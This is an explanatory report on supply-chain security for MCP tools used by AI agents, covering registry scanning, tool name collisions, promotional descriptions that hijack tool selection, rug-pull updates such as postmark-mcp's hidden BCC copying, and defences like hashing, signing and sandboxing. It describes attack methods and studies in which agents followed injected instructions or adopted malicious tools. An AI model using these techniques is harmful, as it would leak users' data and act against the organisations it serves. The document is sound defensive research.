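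A real registry has the opposite mix, with far more good tools than bad. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 submissions are malicious and resemble these Trojans. At the measured rates, the combined scanner would catch about 92 of them but also flag some 6,500 harmless submissions, so a reviewer would have to check roughly 70 flagged servers for each malicious one found. Cisco's scanner would catch only about 37, but it would raise only around 60 false alarms, so more than a third of its warnings would be correct. Cisco's scanner is more useful for a registry with few reviewers, even though it would let about 63 malicious servers through.

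The scanners' performance also depended on the type of harm. Cisco's scanner missed only 5% of the small tools that sent the user's data to a remote address, but it missed every one that inserted false records into a database or tied up the processor. Code that contacts a strange address looks suspicious in almost any tool, whereas many tools normally write to a database. A scanner would need to compare the code with the tool's stated purpose to tell harmful writes from legitimate ones, and Hu and colleagues recommend this as the next step.

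The experiment's figures may not fully apply elsewhere. The malicious code contacted addresses on the researchers' own machine instead of real attackers' servers, which could make some samples look more innocent than real malware. The harmless set could also contain a few undiscovered malicious tools. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the flagged tools and found no clear malicious behaviour, so undiscovered malware is unlikely to explain the high rate of false alarms.

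A registry can't scan a remote server's source code if the operator keeps the code private, so it has to rely on watching how the server behaves in a test environment. Even when the registry can scan a tool's own code and finds it clean, the tool can still bring in harmful packages indirectly.

### Approval by a user or by the agent

Once a server is in the registry, the person installing it usually sees a name, a short description and perhaps a command. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* examined how text from outside can add a server to a coding assistant's settings. Most of the assistants with this weakness, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, asked the user to confirm at least once before changing the settings file. Their makers did not consider this a vulnerability because the user had allowed the change, but a user could allow it without knowing what the new settings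 would do.

In the version of the code editor Windsurf that OX tested, a malicious web page could cause the assistant to register a new local server without asking for confirmation, and that server then ran the attacker's commands. The attacker didn't need a false identity or a marketplace listing, because the agent completed the registration. An agent that can edit its own list of servers can bypass every earlier check, so write access to that list needs to be controlled as strictly as permission to install software.

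A confirmation box can stop a silent installation. It works better when it displays the full command and the publisher's verified name, but it can't show an ordinary user whether several hundred lines of code are safe.

Some agents look for new tools on their own, so the language model has to decide whether a tool is safe to add. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), using eight popular GitHub projects. They inserted harmful code into the projects to make 371 malicious samples, gave each one to an agent as text and asked it to turn the project into an MCP tool. The agents could refuse if they noticed a problem, but rarely did. GPT-4o refused one of the 371 samples (0.27%), and the most cautious of the six models refused 7.28%.

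When the researchers told the agent to assess the project's safety and refuse anything unsafe, the refusal rate rose from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could therefore detect much of the harmful code but had not checked for it while focused on the task. With the instruction, they still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. These rates also don't show how many harmless projects the same instruction would lead an agent to reject.

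These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones read code much better. However well a model reads code, a separate program or person should decide whether to admit a tool, because an agent trying to finish a task has a reason to accept a convenient one. The agent can propose a tool and wait for that decision.

### Registries that an administrator controls

An organisation can keep its own registry and let only administrators add tools to it. Narajala, Huang and Habler (2025) proposed a detailed version in *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting*. Their design follows the zero-trust principle, under which a system verifies every request, even from inside the network. Administrators register the agents and the tools, and policies determine which agent may use which tool. Agents receive credentials for a tool only when they need them. Restricting registration to administrators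 blocks the simplest form of squatting, in which a stranger adds an entry to the registry.

The design also gives each tool a trust score that takes into account the tool's version and known vulnerabilities. A low score can alert an administrator to an outdated tool with a published flaw. A high score is harder to interpret, because a malicious tool written last week has no known vulnerabilities and may be up to date. The score measures how well maintained a tool appears to be, so an administrator should not use it in place of a review.

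An internal registry also needs someone with the time to run it. When a review takes weeks, developers have an incentive to connect tools without registering them, and the registry then covers only some of the tools the organisation's agents use.

### Enforcing the list at the moment of the call

A list of approved tools gives no protection if agents can call tools that aren't on it. *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, says organisations commonly make the mistake of keeping the registry as a document while their agents continue to call any tool they can reach. The guide recommends that each entry record the tool's approved version, the permissions it needs, the sensitivity of the data it handles, and the dates its review took place and will expire.

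In the setup that AWS describes, a call then passes through several checks.

1. The agent sends its call to a gateway, a program that stands between the agents and all the tools.
2. The gateway looks for the tool among those that administrators have connected.
3. A policy engine checks whether this agent may use this tool, and refuses unless a rule explicitly allows it.
4. The gateway forwards the call, using credentials that the organisation has set up for the tool.
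5. A separate process regularly compares the agents' actual settings with the registry and reports any differences.

The third step is easy to leave out. Amazon's gateway allows calls by default, so once an administrator connects a tool, any agent that can reach the gateway can use it. A company could connect a payroll tool for one agent and unintentionally give it to all of them. The network also has to block other routes, or an agent could skip the gateway and contact a server directly.

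Developers' own machines need a different arrangement, because code editors often start MCP servers locally. AWS describes a list of approved servers that the editor downloads when it starts and then refreshes, typically every 24 hours. The editor blocks servers that aren't on the list and shuts down any that administrators have removed. With a 24-hour refresh, a server found to be malicious can keep running for up to a day after administrators remove it from the list. The method also works only if the editor applies the list, so the organisation can't use it to control editors that lack this feature.

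Enforcement at the call confirms that the agent is using an approved entry under a rule that allows it, but the protection this gives still depends on the quality of the original review. If a reviewer approved a stock-news server whose code also copies passwords, the gateway will correctly forward every request for headlines, and the server will keep copying passwords.

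## Tools with the same name or the same job

Even when every tool in a pool has passed review, a request can still go to the wrong one. Suppose a company's agent connects to two approved servers that each offer a tool named `search`. One searches the company's private files and the other searches the web. An employee asks what the company agreed with a supplier, Hartmann, about ending its contract, and the model produces this call:

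```json
{
  "name": "search",
  "arguments": { "query": "Hartmann contract termination settlement" }
}
```

The call specifies a tool name but not a server, so the host (the application around the model) has to work out where to send it.

| What the host does with the second `search` | What the model sees | Where the query goes |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the first one | One `search`, from the server that loaded last | To that server, whichever it is |
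| Raises an error | No working `search` until somebody fixes the conflict | Nowhere |
| Adds a prefix to each name | `files_search` and `web_search` | To the server of the tool the model picks |

Overwriting is the dangerous case. If the web server loads last, an outside company receives the query and learns that this firm is settling with Hartmann. The employee gets web pages instead of the contract and may blame a poor search. It's worse if the host overwrites only its routing table and still shows the model the file server's definition. The model then writes a query for a private search, perhaps with more confidential detail, and the host sends it to the web. If a public question goes to the file server instead, private documents enter the context, and the model may quote them in an answer meant for outsiders.

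Raising an error when two tools share a name protects the data but stops the agent's work. It also lets a malicious server easily disable a competing tool by offering one with the same name. Adding a prefix to the tool names keeps both tools usable, although the model can still pick the wrong one.

### How often names collide

Microsoft Research's survey of 1,470 servers found name collisions among 775 tools, about 6% of the 12,643 whose schemas it measured. The most common was `search`, which appeared on 32 servers. The ten most common also included `send_message`, on nine servers, and `execute_command`, on eight. Calling either of those on the wrong server could do more damage than a misdirected search.

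A collision affects an agent only if it connects to at least two servers that share a tool name. For ten servers picked at random from the survey, the chance that at least two offer `search` is about 2%. The real rate of accidental collisions is probably higher, because other names can collide too and people don't pick servers at random. An attacker can also cause a collision deliberately by copying any useful name.

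Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined records of 367,174 tools from five registries. After removing duplicates and incomplete records, they had 288 records of tools that send email. Of these, 169 shared the name `send_email`, ignoring case and punctuation, but they used 78 different sets of parameters. A host that confuses two of them may therefore send arguments that the receiving tool rejects, but by then the wrong server already has the contents of the email.

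Checking for identical names also misses near-duplicates. Microsoft Research found separate tools called `web_search`, `search_web`, `websearch` and `search-web`. *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to MCP systems, puts identical and look-alike names under one heading, "Tool Shadowing / Name Spoofing". The two problems need different fixes, though, because a host can detect identical names automatically, while similar names are often legitimate.

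### What the specification says about names

The first common rules for tool names came from SEP-986, a Model Context Protocol proposal that is now final. It recommends that names be 1 to 64 characters long, use only unaccented letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, and be unique "within their namespace". It doesn't define a namespace or specify who assigns one. Its security implications section reads "None", which is fair for a rule about permitted characters but doesn't resolve name collisions.

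The July 2026 text of the Model Context Protocol specification is clearer about tool names, which should be unique within a single server. Two servers can therefore both offer `search` without breaking any rule. Software that combines tools from several servers SHOULD tell them apart, for instance by adding a server identifier as a prefix. The text warns against using a server's own name for itself to do this, because two servers can give the same name. The later draft keeps this wording.

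That warning qualifies Microsoft Research's advice that hosts build namespaces from server names. If a malicious server is named `files`, a prefix taken from that name makes its tool look like the company's private search. The host has to use an identifier that the server can't set for itself, such as the label the user gave it in the settings file or a publisher name that a registry has verified. A prefix that the server adds to its tool names doesn't help either, since the rules allow any server to offer a tool called `files.search`.

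Joining the server name and the tool name can also give two tools the same name. With an underscore as the separator, a tool `web_search` on the server `files` and a tool `search` on the server `files_web` both become `files_web_search`. The host can avoid this by storing the server and tool names separately and refusing any combined name already in use.

According to Microsoft Research, in 2025 OpenAI's Agents SDK raised an error when two tools had the same name, while Claude Code added prefixes. Li, Qiao and Gao treat it as normal for MCP hosts in 2026 to join the server and tool names into one field. Many applications also have built-in tools, for reading files or running commands, for example, and these need the same protection. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends identifying each tool by its origin as well as its name,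 so that a server can't register `read_file` and receive calls meant for the host's own `read_file`.

### Different names for the same job

Even when each tool name maps to a single server, the model still has to choose between tools that do the same job. For example, a pool might contain two web-search tools from different publishers, one of which secretly records every query. The tools have different names, but their definitions don't show which one records queries.

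Models don't choose evenly even when all the tools are honest. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, built ten groups of five interchangeable tools and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times, changing the order so that each tool came first once. If K tools can do the job and tool i gets a share Pᵢ of the choices, the bias is

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

An even split scores 0, and a model that always picks the same one of five tools scores 0.8. The seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.25 and 0.37, so 25% to 37% of their choices would have to move to other tools to make the split even. When no tool had a clear advantage, the models tended to pick one near the top of the list.

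A publisher can make an agent more likely to choose its tool by rewording the tool's description. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some description edits made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool up to ten times as often, although the tool itself had not changed.

Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment for *Les Dissonances*, using models from 2024. They took 18 real tools for web search, speech and web browsing, and had a program write a competing description for each. These descriptions stressed qualities, such as efficiency, that seemed to make the models more likely to choose a tool. They then offered four models each original tool alongside its competitor. The models used the competitor more than half the time in 60 of the 72 combinations of tool and model. In a separate trial, Qwen2.5 chose a search tool described as low-latency over Google Search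 for all 30 queries.

GPT-4o-mini never chose the competitors to You Search and Jina Search, probably because the original descriptions already stressed the same qualities. Llama 3.1 was the least affected model, but mostly because it tended to call whichever tool was listed first. This would also have helped an attacker whose tool was listed first.

### Getting through the search as well

When an agent searches a large catalogue for tools, a malicious tool must appear in the search results before the model can choose it. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that uses a single tool description designed to succeed at both steps. The attacker can't see the tool library or query the search program or the model, so they have to develop the description using substitutes.

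In a library of 9,650 benign tools, the search returned the single malicious tool among its top five results for 95% to 97% of requests, depending on the version of the attack. GPT-4o then chose it for 84% to 85% of all requests. In a library of 199 tools, GPT-4o chose it for 92% to 96% of requests. The libraries differ in more than size, so the comparison is rough. Still, thousands of benign tools gave little protection, because the search showed the model only four of them alongside the malicious one.

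Both steps mattered. In a test on one task, a tool whose description was written only to match requests appeared in the results every time, but GPT-4o chose it 5% of the time. With the complete description, GPT-4o chose it 99% of the time.

The defences that Shi and colleagues tried did not work well. Two methods of training a model to ignore injected instructions failed, and the attack succeeded 99.71% of the time against one of them. One version of the attack writes its malicious tool descriptions in ordinary prose, and a filter for unnatural text missed about 86% of these. This is unsurprising, since honest publishers also write fluent descriptions of useful tools.

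### From being chosen to doing harm

Once the model calls an attacker's tool, the call must still do something harmful for the attack to succeed. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* measures the whole attack by combining a misleading tool name or description with a harmful second step. In its name-collision test, the malicious tool has the legitimate tool's name plus a version-like ending, so the test doesn't cover how hosts handle identical names.

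| How the tool attracts the call | What the tool does next | Average success, ten models | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar name | Returns a false error containing instructions | 14.6% | 0% |
| Promotional description | Returns a false error containing instructions | 30.4% | 1.3% |
| Promotional description | Returns a message posing as the user | 32.4% | 0% |
| Promotional description | Asks for information the task doesn't need | 42.5% | 86.3% |

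With the same second step, a promotional description worked about twice as often as a similar name. These scores don't measure tool selection alone, as the GPT-5 column shows. The last attack can succeed only if the model calls the promoted tool, so GPT-5 must have called it in at least 86% of those runs. Its low scores in the two rows above therefore probably reflect its refusal to follow instructions in tool results, which hardly ever worked on it when used alone. That refusal doesn't protect against a tool that quietly records the arguments of an ordinary call, as the web server in the Hartmann example could.

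### What still sways the models of 2026

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer models are still vulnerable. *Spoofing the Toolbox* reran ToolHijacker with ten tools available, and the attack succeeded in 62% to 72% of cases on Qwen3.8, a 2026 model, and in 81% to 89% on GPT-5. The study's own descriptions, which sound more natural, succeeded about 75% of the time on Qwen3.8 and 90% to 92% on GPT-5.

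Li, Qiao and Gao looked at ordinary differences between honest tools. In August and September 2026, they tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus on five tasks, such as sending an email or placing an order. In each of their main comparisons, the tools differed in only one field, and the researchers varied the order. They then fitted this model of the choice among m tools:

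Pr(the model picks tool i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the more common form of the field (or, for descriptions, the fuller text) and 0 otherwise, β is the effect of that difference, and γᵢ is the effect of the tool's place in the list. Parameters had the largest and most consistent effects. Their median β was 3.82, so for two tools in equivalent positions the odds favour the one with the common form by about 46 to 1. For server names the median was 1.48, or about 4 to 1.

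A parameter's name can affect which tool a model chooses. When one of two email tools called its recipient field `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose that tool 1% to 10% of the time, compared with 35% to 51% when the field was called `receiver`. Li, Qiao and Gao suggest that `recipient_id` sounds like an account number, whereas the requests contained email addresses. By contrast, parameters mattered least in *BiasBusters*, but Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the parameters' descriptions and left their names unchanged.

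Tool names rarely had a clear effect on which tool a model chose. When two order-placing tools differed only in the server or tool name, each of the five models picked the first-listed tool in 92% to 100% of trials. But when the user asked to copy somebody in on an email and only one tool had a field for that, every model chose that tool, even when it was listed second.

Li, Qiao and Gao turned the models' reasoning off or down to its minimum and did not run the tools. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026. More reasoning might make models less likely to choose the first tool, but it can't show which of two equally suitable tools is trustworthy, because the definitions don't contain that information.

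### Deciding which tool gets the call

A namespace identifies which tool a name refers to, but it doesn't make the model prefer the safer tool. In the 2026 experiment, server names often changed which tool the models chose, but the direction varied between models and tasks, so the models were not treating the names as a consistent sign of trust. The host therefore has to act on a tool's origin itself rather than rely on the model to do so.

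The simplest fix is to remove duplicates, so that the pool has one tool for each job. Someone chooses between the two web-search tools once, based on their publishers and reviews, and the model sees only the chosen one. The agent then has no fallback if that tool fails, and finding duplicates takes work. Comparing names would miss many, since about a third of the email-sending tools went by 65 other names. Li, Qiao and Gao had a language model group tools by description, but a malicious publisher writes its tool's description and can make a duplicate look like something else.

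The host can hard-code which tool handles a sensitive function. For example, it can show the model a single `send_email` function, always forward that call to the company's mail server and refuse to load any other tool for sending email. In the Hartmann example, it would do the same for searches of company files. Wording then has no influence on where the message goes. An administrator has to decide which functions are sensitive, and the rule covers only the tools that somebody has classified correctly. An agent that can run arbitrary commands could still send an email without using the approved function.

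Where the model needs a choice, the host can replace the publishers' descriptions with its own. Two search tools might get the same neutral sentence, plus a plain statement of any real difference. This removes the promotional text and most opportunities for ToolHijacker, if the search step also uses the new descriptions. The parameters would still influence the choice, because the server expects particular field names. Li, Qiao and Gao found that giving the fields identical descriptions removed the penalty for `recipient_id`, so a host should rewrite those descriptions as well. Rewriting a large catalogue is a lot of work, and a language model that drafts the new text from the old may repeat the publisher's claims.

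Blankenstein and colleagues tested a different remedy, in which a small model picks out the tools that can do the job and the program chooses one of them at random. The small model almost never included an unsuitable tool, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice makes competition between publishers fairer, but it gives a malicious tool the same share of calls as an honest one. An attacker competing with four honest tools would get a fifth of the calls by publishing one malicious tool, and three sevenths by publishing three. The host should therefore remove untrusted tools before it chooses at random.

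The last safeguard is to ask the user. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients SHOULD request confirmation for sensitive operations and show the tool's inputs before sending them. Neither recommendation includes identifying the server, so a prompt that shows only `search` and the query would look the same for both tools in the Hartmann example. The prompt should name the destination, using the host's own record of the server's identity, and show the exact text that will leave the company. Showing the publisher's description adds little protection. In the *Spoofing the Toolbox* study, people ranked descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious). The malicious descriptions written by the study's method averaged 4.00, and the honest ones averaged 4.03.

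## When an approved tool changes

Carefully choosing between two tools helps only as long as the chosen tool stays the same. Hosts usually attach approval to a tool's name, but a publisher can change the tool's definition and code without changing its name.

Suppose the stock-news server passes review with an accurate description. A month later, it starts returning a description with an instruction to read a private file. The new text enters the model's context the next time the client lists the tools. This attack, known as a rug pull, has the same effect as tool poisoning but begins after approval.

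The publisher could instead leave the definition alone and release new code that also copies passwords. The model can't see this change, and no check on definitions can detect it. *MCP-38* uses "rug pull" for both changes, and also for a server whose address is redirected to an attacker's machine.

### The postmark-mcp package

In 2025, a developer published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through Postmark, an email service for companies. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that put an extra address in the BCC field of every email. This sent a hidden copy of each message to the developer's server, while the tool's output to the agent showed only that the email had been sent.

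The package also impersonated Postmark, which had not published its MCP server on npm. The developer had copied the code from the company's official GitHub project. Checking the publisher at registration could therefore have kept the package out, but it would not have stopped a genuine maintainer from adding the same line.

Nobody knows how many emails leaked. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth were in active use, which would mean 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 leaked emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at just over 1,643, so Koi's weekly figure probably didn't hold for long. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the release.

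The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies already installed kept working and sending out emails. *Otto-Support*, an account of MCP supply-chain risks by the security company Bishop Fox, notes that users who had pinned an earlier version were unaffected. Those who accepted the update, the default in most package managers, got the altered code.

### Testing the tool update gap

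In the postmark-mcp case, permission granted to one version of a tool carried over to new code that nobody had checked. Kan, Luo and colleagues call this the tool update gap in *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). They tested it in seven agent frameworks, including Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and Claude Code, by installing a harmless tool, such as a Markdown formatter, and then replacing it with an altered version. The new version had the same name, description and schema and did the same job, but also performed one harmful action.

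The three harmful actions were sending a file of made-up credentials to a test receiver, placing an order through a test service, and overwriting a research note. An attack counted as successful only if the receiver, the service or the note showed the intended result. Across the seven frameworks, 97.6% of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 95.9% of their normal tasks, so a user would rarely have noticed anything wrong.

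The experiment used a two-by-two design. The harmful version either went through admission or arrived later as an update. The harm came either from the tool's code or from instructions added to its description for the model to make an extra call. The table shows attack success in the main comparison, averaged over the seven frameworks and three harmful actions.

| When the harmful version arrives | Harm done by the tool's code | Harm done through the model |
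|---|---|---|
| At admission | 0% | 2.9% |
| As a later update | 100% | 20.2% |

The rates at admission are low because the researchers added a scanner there. It used a language model to compare each tool's source code with its description, and a tool could run only if it passed. Each condition had 105 rounds of 20 tasks. The scanner blocked the harmful version in every round when the harm was in the code, and in 95 rounds when it was in the description.

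The frameworks don't include this check by default, and the researchers deliberately did not repeat it when tools were updated. The difference between 0% and 100% is therefore the effect of checking a tool only once, and not a sign that the harmful code was especially hard to detect.

Attacks through the model were less reliable because they depended on the model making an extra call. With the same model, Claude Code made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none. Kan and colleagues suggest that the frameworks' own prompts may explain the difference. The 20.2% figure leaves out some damage, because in many tasks the agent overwrote the research note with the wrong text, which didn't count as a success.

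Changing the model made little difference when the tool's code did the harm. Across four model settings and seven frameworks, the success rate for stealing credentials never fell below 80%. A stronger model wouldn't fix this, because nothing in its context looks suspicious. Asking the user to confirm each call doesn't help much either, because the user doesn't see that the code has changed.

The researchers wrote all the tools themselves, so their results show how easily a harmful update works once a framework accepts it, but not how common such updates are.

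### How a client learns of a new definition

Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client can learn of a changed tool definition in two ways. The first is a change notification. The client opens a long-lived connection with a `subscriptions/listen` request and asks to be notified when the tool list changes. When the server reports a change, the client fetches the list again. The specification forbids servers from sending types of notification that the client hasn't requested, so a client that doesn't subscribe won't receive these notifications.

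The client can also rely on the lifetime that the server attaches to each list, in a field called `ttlMs`. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) treats a list as fresh while

now < t_received + ttlMs

where t_received is the time the client received it. After that, the client should fetch the list again the next time it needs it. A notification ends the lifetime immediately. McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, the proposal that introduced lifetimes, explains that many clients and servers had trouble supporting the long-lived connections that notifications require.

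A tool list's lifetime is only a hint, and the server may change its tools before that lifetime ends. Suppose a client fetches the stock-news server's list at 9:58 with a lifetime of five minutes, and the publisher withdraws a faulty tool at 10:00. Without a notification, the model can still choose that tool until 10:03. If the server has removed the tool, the call fails and the client may fetch a new list early. If the server has only stopped listing it, the faulty code may still run. A client may also keep using an expired list when it can't fetch a new one, for example during a network failure, so a withdrawn tool can remain visible for much longer than five minutes.

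McCaffrey says a malicious server could set a very long lifetime for the cached tool list but considers the risk minimal, because clients can ignore it. This is reasonable for caching, but the server also controls the notifications and the list itself. When an administrator withdraws a tool for security reasons, the host or gateway has to block calls to it directly, whatever the cached list contains.

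A client may show the model a tool definition it cached an hour ago, but the call runs whatever code the server has now.

Neither mechanism requires anyone to approve the new definition. The notification indicates that the list has changed, and the client can load the new text without showing it to the user. In March 2026, *MCP-38* stated that current clients did not alert users to changed definitions. A feature request on Cursor's forum describes the opposite problem, in which a command-line client ignored change notifications until the session restarted. Ignoring notifications delays a rug pull, but it also keeps withdrawn tools in the list.

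### How often tools change

Asking for approval again after every change is practical only if changes are fairly rare. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the official MCP registry for 89 days. About 3.3% of servers changed their registry description within 30 days, so an organisation with 100 typical servers would have three or four to recheck each month. The whole registry, with nearly 19,000 servers, had about 39 description changes a day.

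Rechecking only the servers that had changed most in the past worked poorly. Rechecking 5% of servers this way found about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and periodically checking the full catalogue.

These descriptions are summaries of at most 100 characters, and the model may never receive them. The registry doesn't store the tool definitions themselves, so it can't show when they change.

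The registry does record some other changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 72,606 of its version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or another detail, such as their address, while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the remote address had moved to a different host. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of these moves were malicious, and most were probably routine. But neither the registry nor the client can tell a routine move from a takeover, so Kraishan recommends asking users to consent again when the host changes.

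For *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests over eleven weeks to 59 tools on 16 servers, all pinned to fixed versions. Seven tools changed their responses. Three were weather tools with legitimate content updates, and three changed after a reinstall because of a package they depend on. The researchers found no evidence of malice, but the results show that a tool's behaviour can change even when its version is fixed.

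### Exact hashes and renewed approval

A hash is a short value calculated from the content of a text or file. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different hash. A host can store the hash of each approved tool and compare it with the tool's current hash before use. If the hashes differ, the host blocks the tool until somebody approves the new version.

The host has to hash both the definition and the code, because each hash detects different changes.

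| Change after approval | Hash of the definition | Hash of the installed code |
|---|---|---|
| New description from a remote server | Detects it | Not available |
| New code in a local package | Misses it | Detects it |
| New code on a remote server | Misses it | Not available |
| Same definition at a new address | Misses it | Not available |

A client can't hash code that runs on someone else's server. It can store the server's address and ask for approval if the address changes, but this check doesn't detect new code at the same address. For a sensitive task, an organisation can avoid the problem by running its own reviewed copy of the server.

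Kan and colleagues recommend that permission for a local tool cover only the exact code someone reviewed, including the packages it uses. This would have held back version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp and every harmful update in their experiment. It also holds back every legitimate update, including urgent security fixes, until someone approves it.

A hash can't show whether a change is harmful, so the protection depends on how well the user can review the change before approving the tool again. A prompt that displays only "this tool has changed" gives the user little basis for a decision. It should show the differences between the old and new versions. A reader could easily have missed the harmful line in postmark-mcp, line 231 of its file, but it would have stood out in a comparison with the previous version.

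### Judging which updates are safe

Reviewing every update by hand takes time, so Kan and colleagues tested three ways of automating the decision.

**File similarity.** The first method accepts an update automatically if the new file is similar enough to the approved one. It calculates a distance d between the two versions, with smaller values for more similar files, and accepts the update when

d(old, new) < t

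for a chosen threshold t. The researchers compared the three harmful updates with 40 legitimate ones, half of them small edits and half new features.

| Threshold t | Harmful updates blocked | Legitimate updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 3 of 3 | 22 of 40 |
| 233 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 40 |

Similarity measures how much of a file has changed, but a harmful change can be as small as one line. The similarity threshold that blocked all three harmful updates also rejected every new feature. No threshold could separate the two groups, because two of the harmful updates changed the file less than any of the new features did. In a test on a real code project, a harmful change had a distance of 9, compared with 22 for an ordinary maintenance update.

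Repeating the admission check for each update worked much better. When the code was readable, the scanner rejected 98.3% of the harmful updates, and an inconclusive result also blocked the update, so none of the 1,200 planned tasks ran the harmful code. The scanner accepted all 100 legitimate readable updates. The tools were small, though, and a large update to a complicated server would be harder to judge.

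Results depend heavily on the scanner. The researchers tried two other scanners on readable code. SkillFortify rejected all three harmful packages but also all 20 legitimate ones, while SkillSpector accepted everything. The scanner must also be given the whole program. When the researchers gave the first scanner only 2,000 characters of each harmful tool, which left out the harmful part, it flagged none of the 15 readable samples.

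**Monitored test runs.** The third method runs the updated tool in an isolated environment and records which files it opens and what it sends over the network. In the main test, the method raised an alert in all 30 runs of harmful versions and in none of the 30 runs of harmless ones.

A monitored run on a long document took an average of 113 seconds and used about 0.7 US cents of model time, compared with 18 seconds and 0.5 cents for a code review. Kan and colleagues consider monitored runs costly for repeated checks. But for a pool of 100 tools that each change once a month, one monitored run per update would take about 38 hours of computer time a year and cost around $8. Testing each update with many different inputs would multiply these figures.

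Code review and test runs are less reliable when a publisher conceals what the code does or when the harmful behaviour doesn't occur during the test. They are useful for rejecting bad updates and showing a human reviewer where to look, but an update that passes may still be unsafe.

Chen and colleagues' ProbeID stores a trusted tool's answers to a set of test requests, repeats some of the requests later and blocks the tool if the answers differ too much. In a test of an agent using altered tools, wrong values affected 15 of 16 tasks without the check and 9 with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the changed behaviour.

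ProbeID is suited to tools that start giving false answers. It can't detect a tool that secretly copies data while still returning the correct result, as postmark-mcp did.

### Signed definitions and build records

A client that compares hashes can tell that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP in which the publisher signs each definition with a private key. The definition includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs.

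1. It checks the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. It compares the version number and the hash with those the user approved.
3. It asks the user to approve again if there is a newer version, or if the content has changed under the same version number.
4. It stores the newly approved version and hash.

A signature stops a stranger from altering the definition on its way to the client. It also makes it harder for the publisher to change the definition unnoticed, since any change triggers a new approval request. If the content changes but the version number doesn't, the host would do better to block the tool than to ask for approval again, because a publisher following the rules would have issued a new version.

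This scheme is less able to detect changes to a tool's code. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that later starts searching the user's documents and uploading financial files, while its version number stays at 1.0. They suggest adding to the signed definition a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests its underlying service accepts. But the wallpaper tool could search the documents without changing that contract, so the signed definition would remain valid. To stop it, the host would have to enforce the permissions listed in the definition.

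Bhatt and colleagues have built a working version but do not report tests of how well it stops attacks. Users would gain little from the scheme until publishers managed signing keys and clients supported the checks.

Signed build records do a similar job for code by letting a client verify who published a package and which source code and build process produced it. Kan and colleagues cite Sigstore, a signing system, and SLSA, a standard for build records. These checks can catch a package that someone has swapped or re-signed on its way to the user.

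Neither kind of signature protects against a harmful update if the publisher turns dishonest or an attacker steals the publisher's signing key. The update would then carry a valid signature and an accurate build record.

### Limiting what updated code can do

Some harmful updates will get past every check, so the host also needs to limit what a tool's code can do when it runs. In Kan and colleagues' main experiment, the tool only had to clean up text it received from the agent, so it did not need to open other files or contact other services. A sandbox that blocked both would have prevented all three harmful actions, even with the altered code installed. The researchers recommend such limits but did not measure how well they work.

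For tools that need the network, Bishop Fox recommends a list of permitted destinations and monitoring for unexpected connections. With such a list, the stock-news server could contact its news site but not send stolen passwords to an unknown address. The limits must stay the same when the tool updates. If a new version needs access to another site or folder, the host should ask for approval before granting it.

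A list of allowed destinations would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the tool had to contact Postmark to send any email, and the hidden copies went out as part of those same emails. Blocking the copies would have required checking the recipients. For example, a mail gateway outside the tool could compare the addresses on each outgoing message with those in the agent's call and hold back any message with an extra address.

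## Tools, clients and protocols of different versions

Harm can occur when the model writes a call for one version of a tool and another version runs it, even if both versions are legitimate and approved. These mismatches are hard to notice because an MCP tool call involves three versions that change on different schedules.

| Version | Who sets it | Example | How a client learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
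| Protocol | The MCP maintainers | `2026-07-28` | Every request states it |
| Server | The server's developer | `1.4.0` | From the registry entry, or from the server's results |
| Tool | The server's developer | No standard form | Only if the developer puts it in the name or description |

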